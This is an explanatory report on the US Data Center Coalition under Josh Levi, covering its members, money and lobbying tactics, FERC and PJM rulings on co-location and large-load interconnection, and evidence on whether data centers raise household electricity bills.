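# The Data Center Coalition under Josh Levi: how the US data center industry lobbies

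## Who the coalition is, who pays for it and how it lobbies

The Data Center Coalition (DCC) is the main US trade association for companies that own, operate or lease large amounts of space in data centers, the buildings whose servers run websites, cloud software and artificial intelligence. Technology and data center companies founded it in Virginia in July 2019, and Josh Levi has led it since. Its members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. AI developers train and run their models largely in buildings that companies like these own or rent out, and each new building needs a power connection, an electricity rate, a tax assessment and a permit. The coalition exists to lobby the public bodies involved in these decisions.

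### Data centers, electricity and who decides what

Two kinds of company dominate the industry. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, run very large data centers, mostly for their own cloud and AI services. Colocation providers, such as Digital Realty, build data centers and lease the space to other companies, including hyperscalers. Both measure their sites by electrical capacity, in megawatts (MW). One megawatt covers the average use of roughly 800 American homes, so a 100 MW campus can draw as much power as a small city.

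That power passes through several jurisdictions before it reaches a data center. Power plants sell it in bulk, transmission lines carry it, and a local utility usually delivers it and sends the bill. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale sales and interstate transmission. In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the lines and markets day to day. PJM, the most important operator for this report, covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., including Virginia. It uses auctions to pay suppliers to be available in a future year, and customers pay this capacity price through their bills. Before a power plant or very large customer can join the grid, it must go through interconnection, which is the study, approval and construction required for the new connection. Interconnection involves both federal and state authority, which is one reason it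 is so contested.

State utility commissions set retail electricity rates. They work out how much of a utility's costs each group of customers should cover, known as the cost of service, and set rates to recover that amount. For very large customers, or large loads, a commission may approve a large-load tariff, which sets special terms such as minimum payments, long contracts and financial guarantees. State legislatures decide taxes, and some exempt data centers from sales tax on servers and other equipment, usually in return for investment or jobs. Local governments decide whether to rezone farmland, approve water use and accept noise from backup generators, as Shimel (2026) notes in *Follow the Lobby Money*, an investigation for the publisher Techstrong. A state or locality can also declare a moratorium, a temporary halt to approvals or building. A trade association that wants data centers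 built quickly therefore has to work in Washington, dozens of state capitals and county meeting rooms.

### From Northern Virginia to a national lobby

Levi learned to lobby at the Northern Virginia Technology Council, a business association in the world's largest data center market. He worked there for almost two decades and ended up running policy as a vice president. According to his official biography, the Data Center Coalition's *Josh Levi*, he started the council's data center and cloud committee in 2010. He was already pairing lobbying with economic research before the coalition existed, overseeing a series of reports with the consultancy Mangum Economics on what data centers contributed to Virginia's economy.

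The DCC has its headquarters in Leesburg, in Loudoun County. *Amidst Boom, Data Center Lobby Expands Its Influence, Spending, and Tactics* (Hendrix, 2025) counts more than 200 data centers in the county. Levi explained the choice of location a few months after the founding, in *Introducing the Data Center Coalition*, an interview on Data Centers Today, a blog owned by the developer Vantage Data Centers. He said that every member had facilities in Northern Virginia, that residents and officials there had begun to ask what the buildings were for, and that other states wanted to know how to attract data centers. He described data centers as a sector of their own, "part technology, part energy and part real estate," with risks that few policymakers understood. His priorities already included competitive taxes and energy rates, a reliable grid, friendlier permitting, workforce training and renewable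 energy.

Levi meant to start in Virginia and expand slowly, but the pandemic ended that plan within a year. He told Axios in August 2025 that people were suddenly asking him to call the governor's office in California so that data center staff could get to work. The coalition came to represent the industry nationally much sooner than he had expected.

Levi is now president and CEO, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). Much of his public case is that critics and lawmakers unfairly single out data centers. In the 2025 interview he said that people who blame data centers for strain on the grid look only at demand and leave out supply, including state laws to retire fossil fuel plants after about 20 years of fairly flat electricity use. He made the same complaint in 2026, when a House committee narrowed the Ratepayer Protection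 Act, a bill about who pays for grid upgrades, to cover only data centers.

Levi would rather have regulators and utilities make this case than make it himself, and he told Axios that the utilities were "starting to find some voice." Utilities are useful witnesses because they know the costs, but they are hardly neutral. As Shimel points out, investor-owned utilities generally earn a return on the plants and lines they build, so they stand to profit from a large new customer.

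### Who can join, and who has a say

The founding board had 14 people, representing the founding member companies, and every founder owned or operated data centers. Membership has widened since. The Data Center Coalition's *Join* page set out five tiers from January 2025, and the current Data Center Coalition's *Membership Opportunities* page lists six:

| Tier | Who qualifies | What the coalition offers |
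|---|---|---|
| Executive | Owners or operators with at least 150 MW across multiple US markets | The "highest level of strategic influence" |
| Board | Same as Executive | Guaranteed participation in governance |
| Partner | Same as Executive | Ongoing engagement and collaboration |
| General | Owners or operators of at least one US site, with tangible steps toward 75 MW | Advocacy updates and member communications |
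| Large end user | Companies that run or lease at least 50 MW across two or more US markets for their own use | The general benefits of membership |
| Associate (pre-operational) | Developers who intend to open a site within two years of joining | The general benefits of membership |

The page does not list dues. Only the Board tier explicitly includes a role in governance, although Executive members, who rank above it, presumably have one too. The top three tiers have the same entry requirement, and a company that meets it can also choose General membership. Among the biggest companies, influence therefore depends less on size than on the tier a member chooses and, very likely, what it pays.

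The coalition excludes cryptocurrency miners and companies that mainly trade in land. It also requires members to have their headquarters in North America, Europe or Japan, which shuts out Chinese operators. Suppliers have had their own body, the Industry Advisory Council, since January 2025. According to the Data Center Coalition's *Industry Advisory Council* page, participants receive policy updates, sit on select committees and work groups, and help with advocacy. The page mentions neither a fee nor a board seat. Companies that are primarily utilities cannot take part, which is sensible because the coalition often opposes utilities in rate cases.

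In September 2025 Hendrix named Stack Infrastructure, Digital Realty, CoreWeave and Oracle as members alongside the four technology giants. The Data Center Coalition's *Members* page lists Applied Digital in the General tier and Montera Infrastructure, which has yet to open a building, among the pre-operational associates.

The members' interests are "sometimes aligned, and sometimes competing," Ben Inskeep told Hendrix. Inskeep, a program director at the Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana, a consumer and environmental group, negotiated against the industry over terms for connecting data centers to the grid. He did not say where the members compete, but their business models suggest that tariffs for large loads may be one area. A hyperscaler can sign a long power contract with minimum payments and carry it on its own balance sheet. A colocation provider has to find tenants who will take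 on the same obligation, and a newcomer may struggle to post the guarantee. Strict tariffs should therefore hurt newcomers most, and might even suit an incumbent that wants speculative projects out of the interconnection queue.

Taxes probably divide them in a similar way. When Ohio considered ending new sales tax exemptions, Zach Schiller of the research institute Policy Matters Ohio pointed out that the change would not have affected companies such as Amazon, whose exemptions already run for decades. A developer without an exemption agreement would have had to pay the tax.

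### The money

The nonprofit database Siviq lists the DCC as a 501(c)(6), the federal tax category for business leagues. Such groups get most of their money from their members, and the law does not require them to publish who gave how much. Hendrix found revenue of more than $2.5 million in the coalition's 2023 tax filing, up from $582,558 the year before. Levi said the coalition had 15 full-time staff by September 2025.

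Federal lobbying spending has grown faster still. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, counted $123,000, $125,000 and $360,000 for the first three quarters of 2025. *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump* (Larreal, Dayak and Lozada, 2026) reported more than $500,000 for the fourth quarter, "including $50,000 specifically on data-center-related lobbying." That breakdown is odd because the coalition lobbies on little else. The $50,000 may well be an outside firm's fee, since the law firm Akin Gump has lobbied for the coalition since July 2025. An association normally counts such fees in its own total, and the firm reports the same money as income. If the fourth-quarter figure adds the two filings together, it counts the fee twice, and the true total is closer to $450,000.

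Bisnow's *Data Center Lobbying Muscle Shifts To Statehouses As Local Battles Boil* gives a figure of $420,000 for the first quarter of 2026, again from OpenSecrets. For the second quarter, Shimel found a 284% rise from the same quarter of 2025, which works out at about $480,000.

| Quarter | Federal lobbying by the DCC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $123,000 | OpenSecrets |
| Q2 2025 | $125,000 | OpenSecrets |
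| Q3 2025 | $360,000 | OpenSecrets |
| Q4 2025 | Over $500,000, possibly with an outside fee counted twice | Larreal and colleagues |
| Q1 2026 | $420,000 | Bisnow |
| Q2 2026 | About $480,000, calculated from the percentage rise | Shimel |

The coalition spent about $900,000 in the first half of 2026, up from $248,000 in the first half of 2025. Its 2025 total, between $1 million and $1.1 million, would have taken about two fifths of the revenue in its 2023 filing, so its income has very likely grown since then.

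These sums are modest by Washington standards. Larreal and colleagues reported that in the fourth quarter of 2025 alone, Amazon disclosed more than $4 million in federal lobbying, Google $3.4 million, and the Edison Electric Institute, the association of investor-owned utilities, $2.33 million. Those totals cover every subject the filers lobbied on, from taxes to antitrust, so they cannot be compared directly with the DCC's. Still, they give an idea of how much lobbying power the members retain outside the coalition.

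In Ohio, the coalition and its members have hired at least 51 lobbyists, by Signal Ohio's count, and 33 of them work for Google or Meta. In Virginia, the coalition has retained lobbyists at two law firms, Hunton Andrews Kurth and Troutman Pepper Locke, according to *Lobbyists Employed*, a register that the nonprofit Virginia Public Access Project compiles from state disclosures. One assignment is described broadly as "all matters relating to the competitiveness of Virginia's data center sector."

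### How the coalition works

Hendrix gives the fullest outside account of the DCC's methods in an article for Tech Policy Press, part of a cross-border investigation that the Brazilian news organization Agência Pública led with the Latin American journalism center CLIP. The article describes a small staff active in many places. Within a few months in 2025, Levi testified in Congress, wrote a guest column for an Ohio newspaper and appeared before county commissioners in Calvert, Maryland. The coalition's director of energy policy testified to Pennsylvania's utility commission, and the DCC hired lobbyists in Texas while the state considered legislation on data centers' energy demand. When a reporter in Mississippi asked Levi about the downsides of data center investment, he answered, "From my perspective, there aren't any negatives."

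The coalition rarely takes part in formal proceedings alone. The Indiana talks ended in a settlement between a utility, the state's consumer advocate, Inskeep's group, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the DCC. Google and Amazon had each filed testimony, and the coalition also brought its own experts. A consumer group with a handful of staff therefore had to respond to the same side several times. The coalition can still lose, as it did in an Ohio case over a large-load tariff, but within months it won a governor's veto there that preserved tax exemptions.

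The coalition also addresses the public through groups that do not carry its name. In Virginia it set up Virginia Connects, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which may advocate on issues without naming its donors. The group sent text messages and mailers while state legislators were considering limits on the industry. It also posted videos, including one that showed Virginia's data centers alongside images of fighter jets and Xi Jinping. One video had 5.7 million views on an account with fewer than 200 subscribers. Google's advertising records show that a Richmond public affairs agency promoted the videos, so most of those views presumably came from paid placement. Levi told the *Prince William Times* that the group existed to "educate and engage with Virginians" and would not support campaigns or candidates. The coalition does that through a separate political action committee, which gave $50,000 to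 leadership committees in the Virginia House and smaller amounts to 34 state lawmakers.

Bisnow reported in 2026 that the coalition had extended its local campaigns beyond Virginia to Texas, Ohio, Pennsylvania and a few other states. In Ohio, its nonprofit uses the name Connected Ohio and has spent more than $10,000 on Facebook advertisements, according to Signal Ohio.

Community groups resent the industry's secrecy most. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and residents may learn how much water and power a project needs only after the vote. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, told Hendrix, "So basically we gather information after the fact." A DCC representative had argued earlier that figures on energy use could reveal trade secrets. Levi defended the agreements by saying that companies may share more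 with local officials when they have that protection. That may help officials, but it doesn't give residents any more information.

Asked about the coalition's growth, Levi said it had increased its advocacy and communications because the industry was investing to meet "unprecedented demand" for digital services. He did not dispute the account of what the DCC does, which is solid because it rests on tax filings, advertising records and public proceedings. The effect of that work is harder to establish, because Hendrix interviewed mostly the coalition's opponents about it, and they have their own reasons to describe the coalition as formidable.

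### Newer groups in the same fight

The DCC is now one of many groups lobbying on data centers. In *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*, Cama (2026) counted more than 200 companies and groups that reported federal lobbying on data centers in the second quarter of 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. The lobbying has not always improved as it has grown. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wants data centers built but complained that the builders had been "not really good" at explaining their value to communities.

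Several new organizations now do that explaining. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* dates one of them, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, to November 2025. The following month, *Data centers have a political problem* (Miller, 2025) described a new AI trade group that was giving members of Congress talking points and arranging tours of data centers. Miller attributed the industry's alarm to elections that candidates had won by campaigning against new sites. In August 2026 an AI advocacy group began a pro-data-center push in battleground states (Curi, 2026, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*). In November a national nonprofit formed to fight what it calls misinformation about the industry (Everett, 2026, *Data Centers Work*). Days later Google and Meta helped launch Alabama's first statewide data center association (Everett, 2026, *Google, Meta help launch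 Alabama trade association for data center industry*). Both companies already belonged to the DCC, and they seem to want local advocates as well as a national one.

The new group with the most powerful backers is the American Infrastructure Alliance, launched in September 2026. In its launch release, it described itself as the first nationwide coalition of labor and business in this field (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026). Its backers are OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and QTS, a data center operator that Blackstone owns, along with five building-trades unions, including the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers. According to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026), the alliance has a multimillion-dollar budget and plans to begin in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. It plans to have union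 members help persuade state and local officials, which the DCC cannot easily copy because none of its membership tiers is open to unions.

The alliance also wants to work with state and local officials on standards and guardrails for data centers in 2027, and hopes to avoid moratoriums in return. Levi, by contrast, objects to rules written for data centers alone. Both groups want construction to continue and may never disagree publicly, but his objection will be harder to defend if well-known developers willingly accept such rules. The alliance's polling in Ohio helps explain its approach. Nichols reported that 67% of respondents viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably, and that opinion reversed once the survey described data centers that pledge to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. Respondents had no way to know whether a developer would keep those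 pledges.

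## Getting connected to the grid: FERC, permits and the AI argument

A developer can usually build a data center in 18 to 24 months, but a new power plant typically takes three to five years and a transmission line seven to ten. The Data Center Coalition's *DCC Comments on the Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), sent to the Energy Department that May, takes these figures from the consultancy McKinsey and adds that developers would ideally get electricity in about two years. Much of the DCC's federal lobbying aims to close the gap between how fast data centers can be built and how fast they can get power.

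### How a large data center gets power

A developer starts with the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the new demand, works out what upgrades they need and negotiates a contract, often with a financial guarantee. PJM has no queue of its own for large customers. It relies on utilities to report the demand they expect to add, then decides how much of it to include in its long-term forecast (PJM 2026). PJM uses that forecast to determine how much generating capacity to buy and which regional lines to plan, according to *Planning*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report. Once the local and neighboring utilities have built the upgrades, the data center can switch on.

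Any of these steps can stall. A site that fails an initial grid stability check may need six to nine months of further analysis, according to *FERC Orders on Large Loads and Co-Location*, a briefing from the consultancy Brattle (Levitt and Mohan, 2026). Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* indicates that a data center that wants ordinary firm service in PJM would probably have to wait for every necessary network upgrade. New power plants wait in a separate interconnection queue, so there may still be too little electricity available when a line is finished.

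### What Levi asked of Congress

Levi testified before a House Oversight subcommittee on April 1, 2025, at a hearing titled "America's AI Moonshot." In *Written Testimony of Josh Levi*, he called timely access to reliable energy the industry's "greatest challenge." He asked for more transmission planning, faster interconnection and a broad overhaul of federal permitting. The overhaul would expand changes to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. It would also shorten court challenges and simplify permits for interstate power lines and nuclear plants.

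Levi also wanted a strategic transformer reserve, a national stock of the equipment that raises and lowers voltage between power plants, lines and customers. Some data center equipment already took more than two years to arrive. He supported more domestic manufacturing and simpler, standardized designs.

His request on utility risk was vaguer. If a data center never opens, the utility that built for it can be left with costly equipment and no customer to pay for it, so some utilities demand large guarantees in advance. Levi said these guarantees tied up capital and were discouraging investment in some markets. He urged Congress to explore "mechanisms or programs" that would give utilities certainty, but he named none. If the customer posts less security and the utility is still protected, someone else has to carry the risk, presumably the taxpayer in a federal program.

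### The AI argument

Levi presented all of this as a matter of national competition. He told the subcommittee that the United States had about 40% of the world's data center capacity and had to act now to keep its lead in AI. The coalition had made the same case to the White House a few weeks earlier, in comments on the administration's planned AI strategy. The Data Center Coalition's *AI Action Plan Press Release* reports more than 30 recommendations in those comments and describes data centers as "essential to winning the AI race."

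The finished plan, published in July 2025, gave the industry much of what it wanted on permits. S&P Global reported that the administration would consider a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers that would not require notification before construction. The administration also planned to extend FAST-41, a process for speeding up environmental reviews, to data centers and the energy projects that serve them. In the Data Center Coalition's *AI Action Plan Statement*, Levi said the plan incorporated many of the coalition's recommendations, and he called for more work on transmission, interconnection and supply chains. The administration was already receptive to the coalition's case, though. E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, describing a global competition that "we want the United States to win."

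Faster permits justified by AI would also help the data centers described in an appendix to Levi's testimony that handle search, streaming, banking and social media. Other industries can use the same argument. ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules* reports that American Transmission, a power line company, objected to a federal rule requiring competitive bidding for some transmission projects. The company said bidding added 18 to 24 months, which it called "a catastrophe in the race for AI dominance." Competition with other countries may be a good reason to build quickly, but it doesn't determine who should pay or which safeguards to drop.

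### Building beside a power plant

A data center can get power sooner by building next to the plant that generates it. This is called co-location, and it may require fewer network upgrades because less of the electricity has to travel across the grid. In some arrangements the plant supplies the data center "behind the meter," before the point where the grid operator measures the power.

Amazon wanted to expand such an arrangement at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. FERC rejected the agreement needed for the expansion on November 1, 2024, the same day it held a conference on co-location, as Utility Dive reported. Three weeks later Constellation, a power plant owner, complained that PJM had no rules for generators that wanted to serve customers this way. In February, FERC (2025) combined that complaint with a broader case and ordered PJM and its transmission owners to justify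 their existing rules or explain how to fix them.

Some transmission-owning utilities wanted PJM to treat all co-located load as network load, meaning demand that is served by the whole grid and charged accordingly. They had a fair point, since a data center still needs electricity when the plant next door breaks down, and panelists at FERC's technical conference broadly agreed that most co-located sites would use some grid energy or services. Gibson Dunn's *FERC Technical Conference Puts Challenges of Powering Data Centers at Center Stage* (2024) also reports that state officials worried that diverting an existing plant to one customer would leave everyone else paying for a replacement. Talen Energy, which wanted to sell Susquehanna's power to Amazon, answered that transmission charges should follow what a customer draws from the grid. The utilities also had money at stake, since a customer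 that avoids network charges contributes less toward their lines.

Aaron Tinjum, who runs the DCC's energy policy, had testified at the conference in favor of keeping behind-the-meter and other arrangements open. On April 23, 2025, the Data Center Coalition (2025) restated his principles in a formal filing and asked FERC for three main things on co-location:

- PJM's tariff, its federally approved book of rates and terms, should expressly allow several configurations, both behind the meter and in front of it.
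- PJM should classify each site by how much it relies on the grid, what services it takes and how it is metered, instead of calling all of it network load.
- FERC should pause the case for 90 days while a settlement judge helped the parties negotiate.

Several power plant owners, including Constellation and Calpine, also wanted the settlement talks. The coalition argued that co-location resulted from poor planning and scarce supply, and that regulators were blaming it for causing them. This argument is more convincing for a data center that brings a new power plant than for one that contracts with an existing reactor, because the latter adds demand without adding supply. PJM's independent market monitor had already suggested at the conference that data centers should finance new generation themselves.

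### Projects that may never be built

The DCC's filing devotes almost as much space to forecasting as to co-location. Developers often report the same planned demand to more than one grid operator, and some projects never go ahead. A forecast that counts every reported project can raise capacity prices and lead utilities to build unneeded lines, but counting too few can leave a region short of power.

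The coalition proposed a commercial readiness check for any addition of 50 MW or more. A utility would have to show PJM that the project had, for example, a signed service agreement, control of its site or progress on permits. PJM would also publish its assumptions, standardize what utilities report and compare old forecasts with what happened. The DCC said PJM could introduce the check under its existing manual, without waiting for a new tariff.

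This proposal was useful, but it was in tension with Levi's testimony three weeks earlier. In the filing, the DCC also asked PJM to count large additions only when "stringent financial commitments" backed them, while Levi had told Congress that heavy financial commitments were discouraging investment. The DCC tried to distinguish the two by saying that its test would apply to the forecast, not to the utilities' connection process. But a developer whose project is missing from the forecast may have no planned lines to serve it.

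PJM has since moved in the direction the coalition wanted. It introduced a standard process for utilities' submissions in 2025, and in September 2026 it began reviewing requests from 12 utilities under new guidelines for judging how likely each project was to go ahead. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor were still dissatisfied in November, when they urged PJM to postpone its December capacity auction until it had cut data centers from the forecast. Their demand goes much further than the DCC's readiness test.

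### What FERC decided on co-location

FERC ruled on December 18, 2025. It found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear and consistent terms for co-located load, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025) explains. It told PJM to offer a choice of four services:

| Service | What the data center gets from the grid |
|---|---|
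| Existing network service | Firm supply for its full demand |
| Interim network service | Supply that PJM can interrupt until the upgrades for network service are ready |
| Firm contract demand | Firm supply up to an amount the customer reserves |
| Non-firm contract demand | Supply that PJM can interrupt, up to an amount the customer reserves |

This was close to the DCC's request for several permitted configurations, and FERC declined to put every co-located site on full network service. It let customers choose a service instead of adopting the case-by-case test. Customers that choose one of the new services must install equipment to keep their grid use within that service's limits. FERC ruled on the written record almost eight months after the coalition's filing, without waiting for a settlement, then called for another round of written argument over rates and terms.

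FERC also made concessions to the utilities and consumer advocates. An existing plant cannot withdraw its capacity from the grid until the upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and its owner must pay for them, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. FERC also limited how much demand a customer can offset with behind-the-meter generation when PJM calculates the customer's transmission charges. It later set the limit at 50 MW per location, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). Data centers on the new contract services must also pay for two basic grid services, keeping frequency steady and restarting after a blackout, based on their entire demand. With that requirement, FERC partly accepted the utilities' argument that a site beside a power plant still depends on the grid.

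PJM then proposed two terms that Levitt and Mohan, who were briefing data center investors, called "commercially unworkable." PJM would have offered non-firm contract service only while the neighboring plant was offline, and it would have ended a customer's service after a single failure to cut demand when told to. On June 18, 2026, FERC rejected both terms, allowed a second failure before termination, and urged PJM to reconsider its June 2029 start date. Levitt and Mohan expected the services by 2028 at the latest, which is still well beyond the two years the coalition considers ideal for a developer who asked for power in 2025.

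### The Energy Department's national proposal

On October 23, 2025, while the PJM case was under way, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider rules for the whole country. FERC opened docket RM26-4 to examine his proposal. Wright wrote that AI and domestic manufacturing would require "unprecedented and extraordinary quantities of electricity," Energy Central reported. The proposal is aimed at loads above 20 MW, according to FERC's guide to the docket. Customers that agreed to reduce their use when the grid was strained might get their grid-connection studies finished within 60 days. Large loads might also pay the full cost of the upgrades they needed, possibly with credits later.

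More than 160 parties commented on the proposal (Camacho, 2025, *Big tech, states and utilities weigh in on DOE data center plan*). Google and other technology companies wanted FERC to encourage co-location. The DCC gave the proposal "qualified support," according to the unsigned Compute Law Blog. One of its reservations was probably about flexibility, since faster grid connections for customers that can cut their demand would be of little use to operators that cannot. In May, the coalition had told the Energy Department that it supported voluntary programs that reward customers for cutting demand, but that many data centers have contracts requiring them to run 99.999% of the time.

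State regulators objected that connecting retail customers was their job and that they were already doing it. NARUC, their national association, pointed to Virginia, where the state commission had ordered the utility Dominion to file its procedures for handling large loads. It also warned that separate federal rules for data centers could raise costs or create discriminatory procedures for other customers. Levi also objects to separate rules, but on behalf of data centers. The Joint Consumer Advocates, from states including Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois, asked for "cooperative federalism" that would preserve state authority, and for clear rules on whose power goes off first in a shortage. The Edison Electric Institute wanted to raise the threshold to 100 MW.

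Some critics of the industry still wanted FERC to act. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) feared a "race to the bottom" in which developers would seek the places with the weakest rules. They asked FERC to approve upgrades only for loads that were certain to be built, and to make those customers pay for the upgrades. Their first condition resembles the DCC's readiness test, although the DCC wanted to apply its test to forecasts.

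FERC missed the department's April 2026 deadline. On June 18, the day it rejected PJM's co-location terms, it ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. FERC (2026) cited "a host of urgent challenges" in serving large loads while keeping power reliable and affordable. The orders covered faster studies, protecting other customers from shifted costs, and new services for flexible and co-located loads. They did not apply to the main Texas grid. White & Case noted that FERC left the national docket open for possible action in regions without such operators. The DCC therefore got federal pressure for faster connections across much of the country, but not a national rule or a guaranteed 60-day study.

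The coalition also asked FERC to dismiss a complaint from PJM's market monitor, as did a group of power plant owners, according to Particle.news' *PJM and Data Center Groups Ask FERC To Toss Market Monitor's Large‑Load*. The monitor had argued that PJM could refuse or delay large loads it could not serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint, but partly because it was considering the same issues in other cases, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*.

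### PJM's rejected plan and its replacement

PJM had meanwhile proposed its own response to the supply shortage, which would let new data centers connect without bringing new generation if they agreed to lose power first when the grid ran short. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026. It found that the rules for cutting off these customers intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). PJM could still go ahead with tracking large users, according to *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026).

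The result was mixed for the DCC's members. The coalition wants demand reductions to be voluntary and paid, whereas PJM had made them a condition of connecting without new supply. But some developers would probably have accepted that condition to get power sooner. FERC's concern for state authority also leaves more of the decision to state commissions, where the coalition has to argue its case one state at a time.

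PJM tried again on November 16, when it and other grid operators answered the June orders. Under its new plan, Fast Energization, PJM would study power plants and large customers together and cut the expected time from two years to one (PJM, 2026). Developers would have to prove their readiness and put up money earlier, which would screen out speculative projects. The DCC had proposed a similar filter in 2025, but only for the forecast, and had said it would not change the connection process. PJM would apply its filter to that process.

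Even a one-year study is six times as long as the Energy Department's 60 days for flexible customers. Levitt and Mohan pointed out in July that the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, already had approval for 90-day studies. Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that PJM's plan would slow both new generation and customer connections. He directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, so he speaks for companies that want power quickly. His worry is plausible, since PJM would be putting large customers into a joint study when it previously had no queue for them. Faster studies would not shorten the wait for transformers and turbines, which Levitt and Mohan put at three to five years.

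PJM filed a second proposal the same day, and this one would add requirements for data centers. It calls for new rules to keep them connected to the grid during routine transmission disturbances. On July 22, 2026, one such disturbance caused nearly 3.9 gigawatts of data centers to switch to their own generators. It was the largest such transfer in PJM's history, and PJM (2026) said it affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. Data centers switch over to protect their servers, but when so many leave at once, the grid suddenly has far more power than it needs.

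## Who pays for the electricity: the coalition's claim and the evidence

Levi told Congress in April 2025 that the coalition's members were "committed to paying their full cost of service" for generating, transmitting and distributing their power. According to Broadband Breakfast, he cited a Virginia legislative audit as evidence that data centers there already did so. The claim has become the coalition's main answer to people who blame its members for higher electricity bills.

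The coalition's claim about full cost of service is narrower than it seems. A data center that pays its full cost of service has paid the share that regulators assigned to it. Its demand may still raise the market price of power, which its neighbors also pay, and the claim does not cover equipment that a utility builds for a data center that never opens. Public debate often treats the fairness of rates, the effect of new demand on market prices and the cost of abandoned projects as one issue. The coalition's evidence is good on the fairness of rates and much weaker on the other two.

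### Whether rates divide costs fairly

State commissions try to divide a utility's costs among customers according to who causes those costs. Fuel costs depend mostly on how much electricity customers use, while the cost of plants and lines depends more on how much they use at peak times. Cost shifting would mean that households pay for costs that data centers caused.

The audit Levi cited came from Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) in December 2024. The consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) analyzed electricity rates for it. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a later E3 paper, reports that the analysis found data centers were paying their proportional share of generation, transmission and distribution costs. This is the coalition's best evidence, because the legislature's own auditor commissioned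 the work and it covers the largest data center market in the world.

Although rates were found to be fair in 2024, JLARC projected that growing data center demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's generation and transmission costs by 2040. E3 also warned that commissions update cost shares only periodically, so households can overpay for a while when data centers grow quickly.

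The DCC paid for E3's later paper, published in May 2026, and reviewed it before publication, although E3 says the conclusions are its own. The consultants reviewed 11 quantitative studies, interviewed four industry experts and analyzed PJM's capacity auctions. They found no quantitative evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past, but acknowledged that few such studies exist and that many show only correlations.

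Some of the evidence they reviewed was their own. Besides the JLARC work, they relied on an E3 study, funded by Amazon, of the company's data centers in four utility territories. It compared what each site paid with what the utility spent to serve it, and found an average surplus of $3.4 million. Such a surplus can lower other customers' rates because much of a utility's spending is fixed and a large new customer helps cover it. But the study's projections to 2030 treated Amazon's sites in isolation and did not model how those sites would change supply and demand.

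The evidence most awkward for the coalition comes from a brief by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. It identified 130 local transmission projects in seven PJM states, costing about $4.36 billion, that utilities tied to data center connections in 2024. The utilities' filings described only six as having no cost for other customers. Beer and colleagues discuss the brief among their forward-looking studies, although it covers projects from a past year. They note that data centers may have repaid some of the money under special contracts that the brief could not account for, and they treat the brief as evidence of poor transparency and bad incentives rather than a final measure of harm.

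That caution is reasonable, but secret contracts also make it hard for outsiders to confirm that the data centers did pay. In *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a research review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026) take the same estimate as a sign that some cost shifting has already happened. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported the review, so hostility to the industry probably doesn't explain the different reading.

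### Capacity prices and household bills

The DCC announced the E3 paper in a release headlined *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026). Further down, the release attributes about half of a recent rise in PJM capacity prices, which feed into household bills, to data center growth. The headline is accurate only if "driving" higher costs means receiving a subsidy, and few readers would take it that way. Beer and colleagues are careful to explain that new demand can raise everyone's rates even when regulators have divided the costs correctly.

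PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26. E3 rebuilt the two auctions in a simplified model of supply and demand, changed the factors one at a time in every possible order, and averaged the results. Load growth added $121, half of the net increase. Tighter supply and changes to PJM's rules together added $171, split almost evenly, while two smaller factors together took off $50. PJM expected about 93% of the load growth to come from data centers, which puts their share of the price increase slightly below half.

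An illustrative example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a home is responsible for 2.5 kilowatts of capacity, or 0.0025 megawatts. Multiplying that by the daily price and by 365 gives the annual cost:

| Capacity price per megawatt-day | Annual cost for the home |
|---|---|
| $28.92 | About $26 |
| $269.92 | About $246 |
| Half of the increase | About $110 |

An actual bill could differ a good deal from this example. The example uses PJM's general price, although some zones cleared higher, and it ignores the reserve that PJM buys on top of expected demand. Suppliers may have bought power in advance, which delays the increase. Customers of Dominion, which owns power plants, saw only a minor effect on their rates, while customers in Pennsylvania and Maryland had some of the largest increases. E3's *Are Data Centers Driving Up Electricity Rates?* (2026) notes that capacity is only one part of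 a bill. The example leaves out energy and transmission charges, and any savings from spreading fixed costs over more customers.

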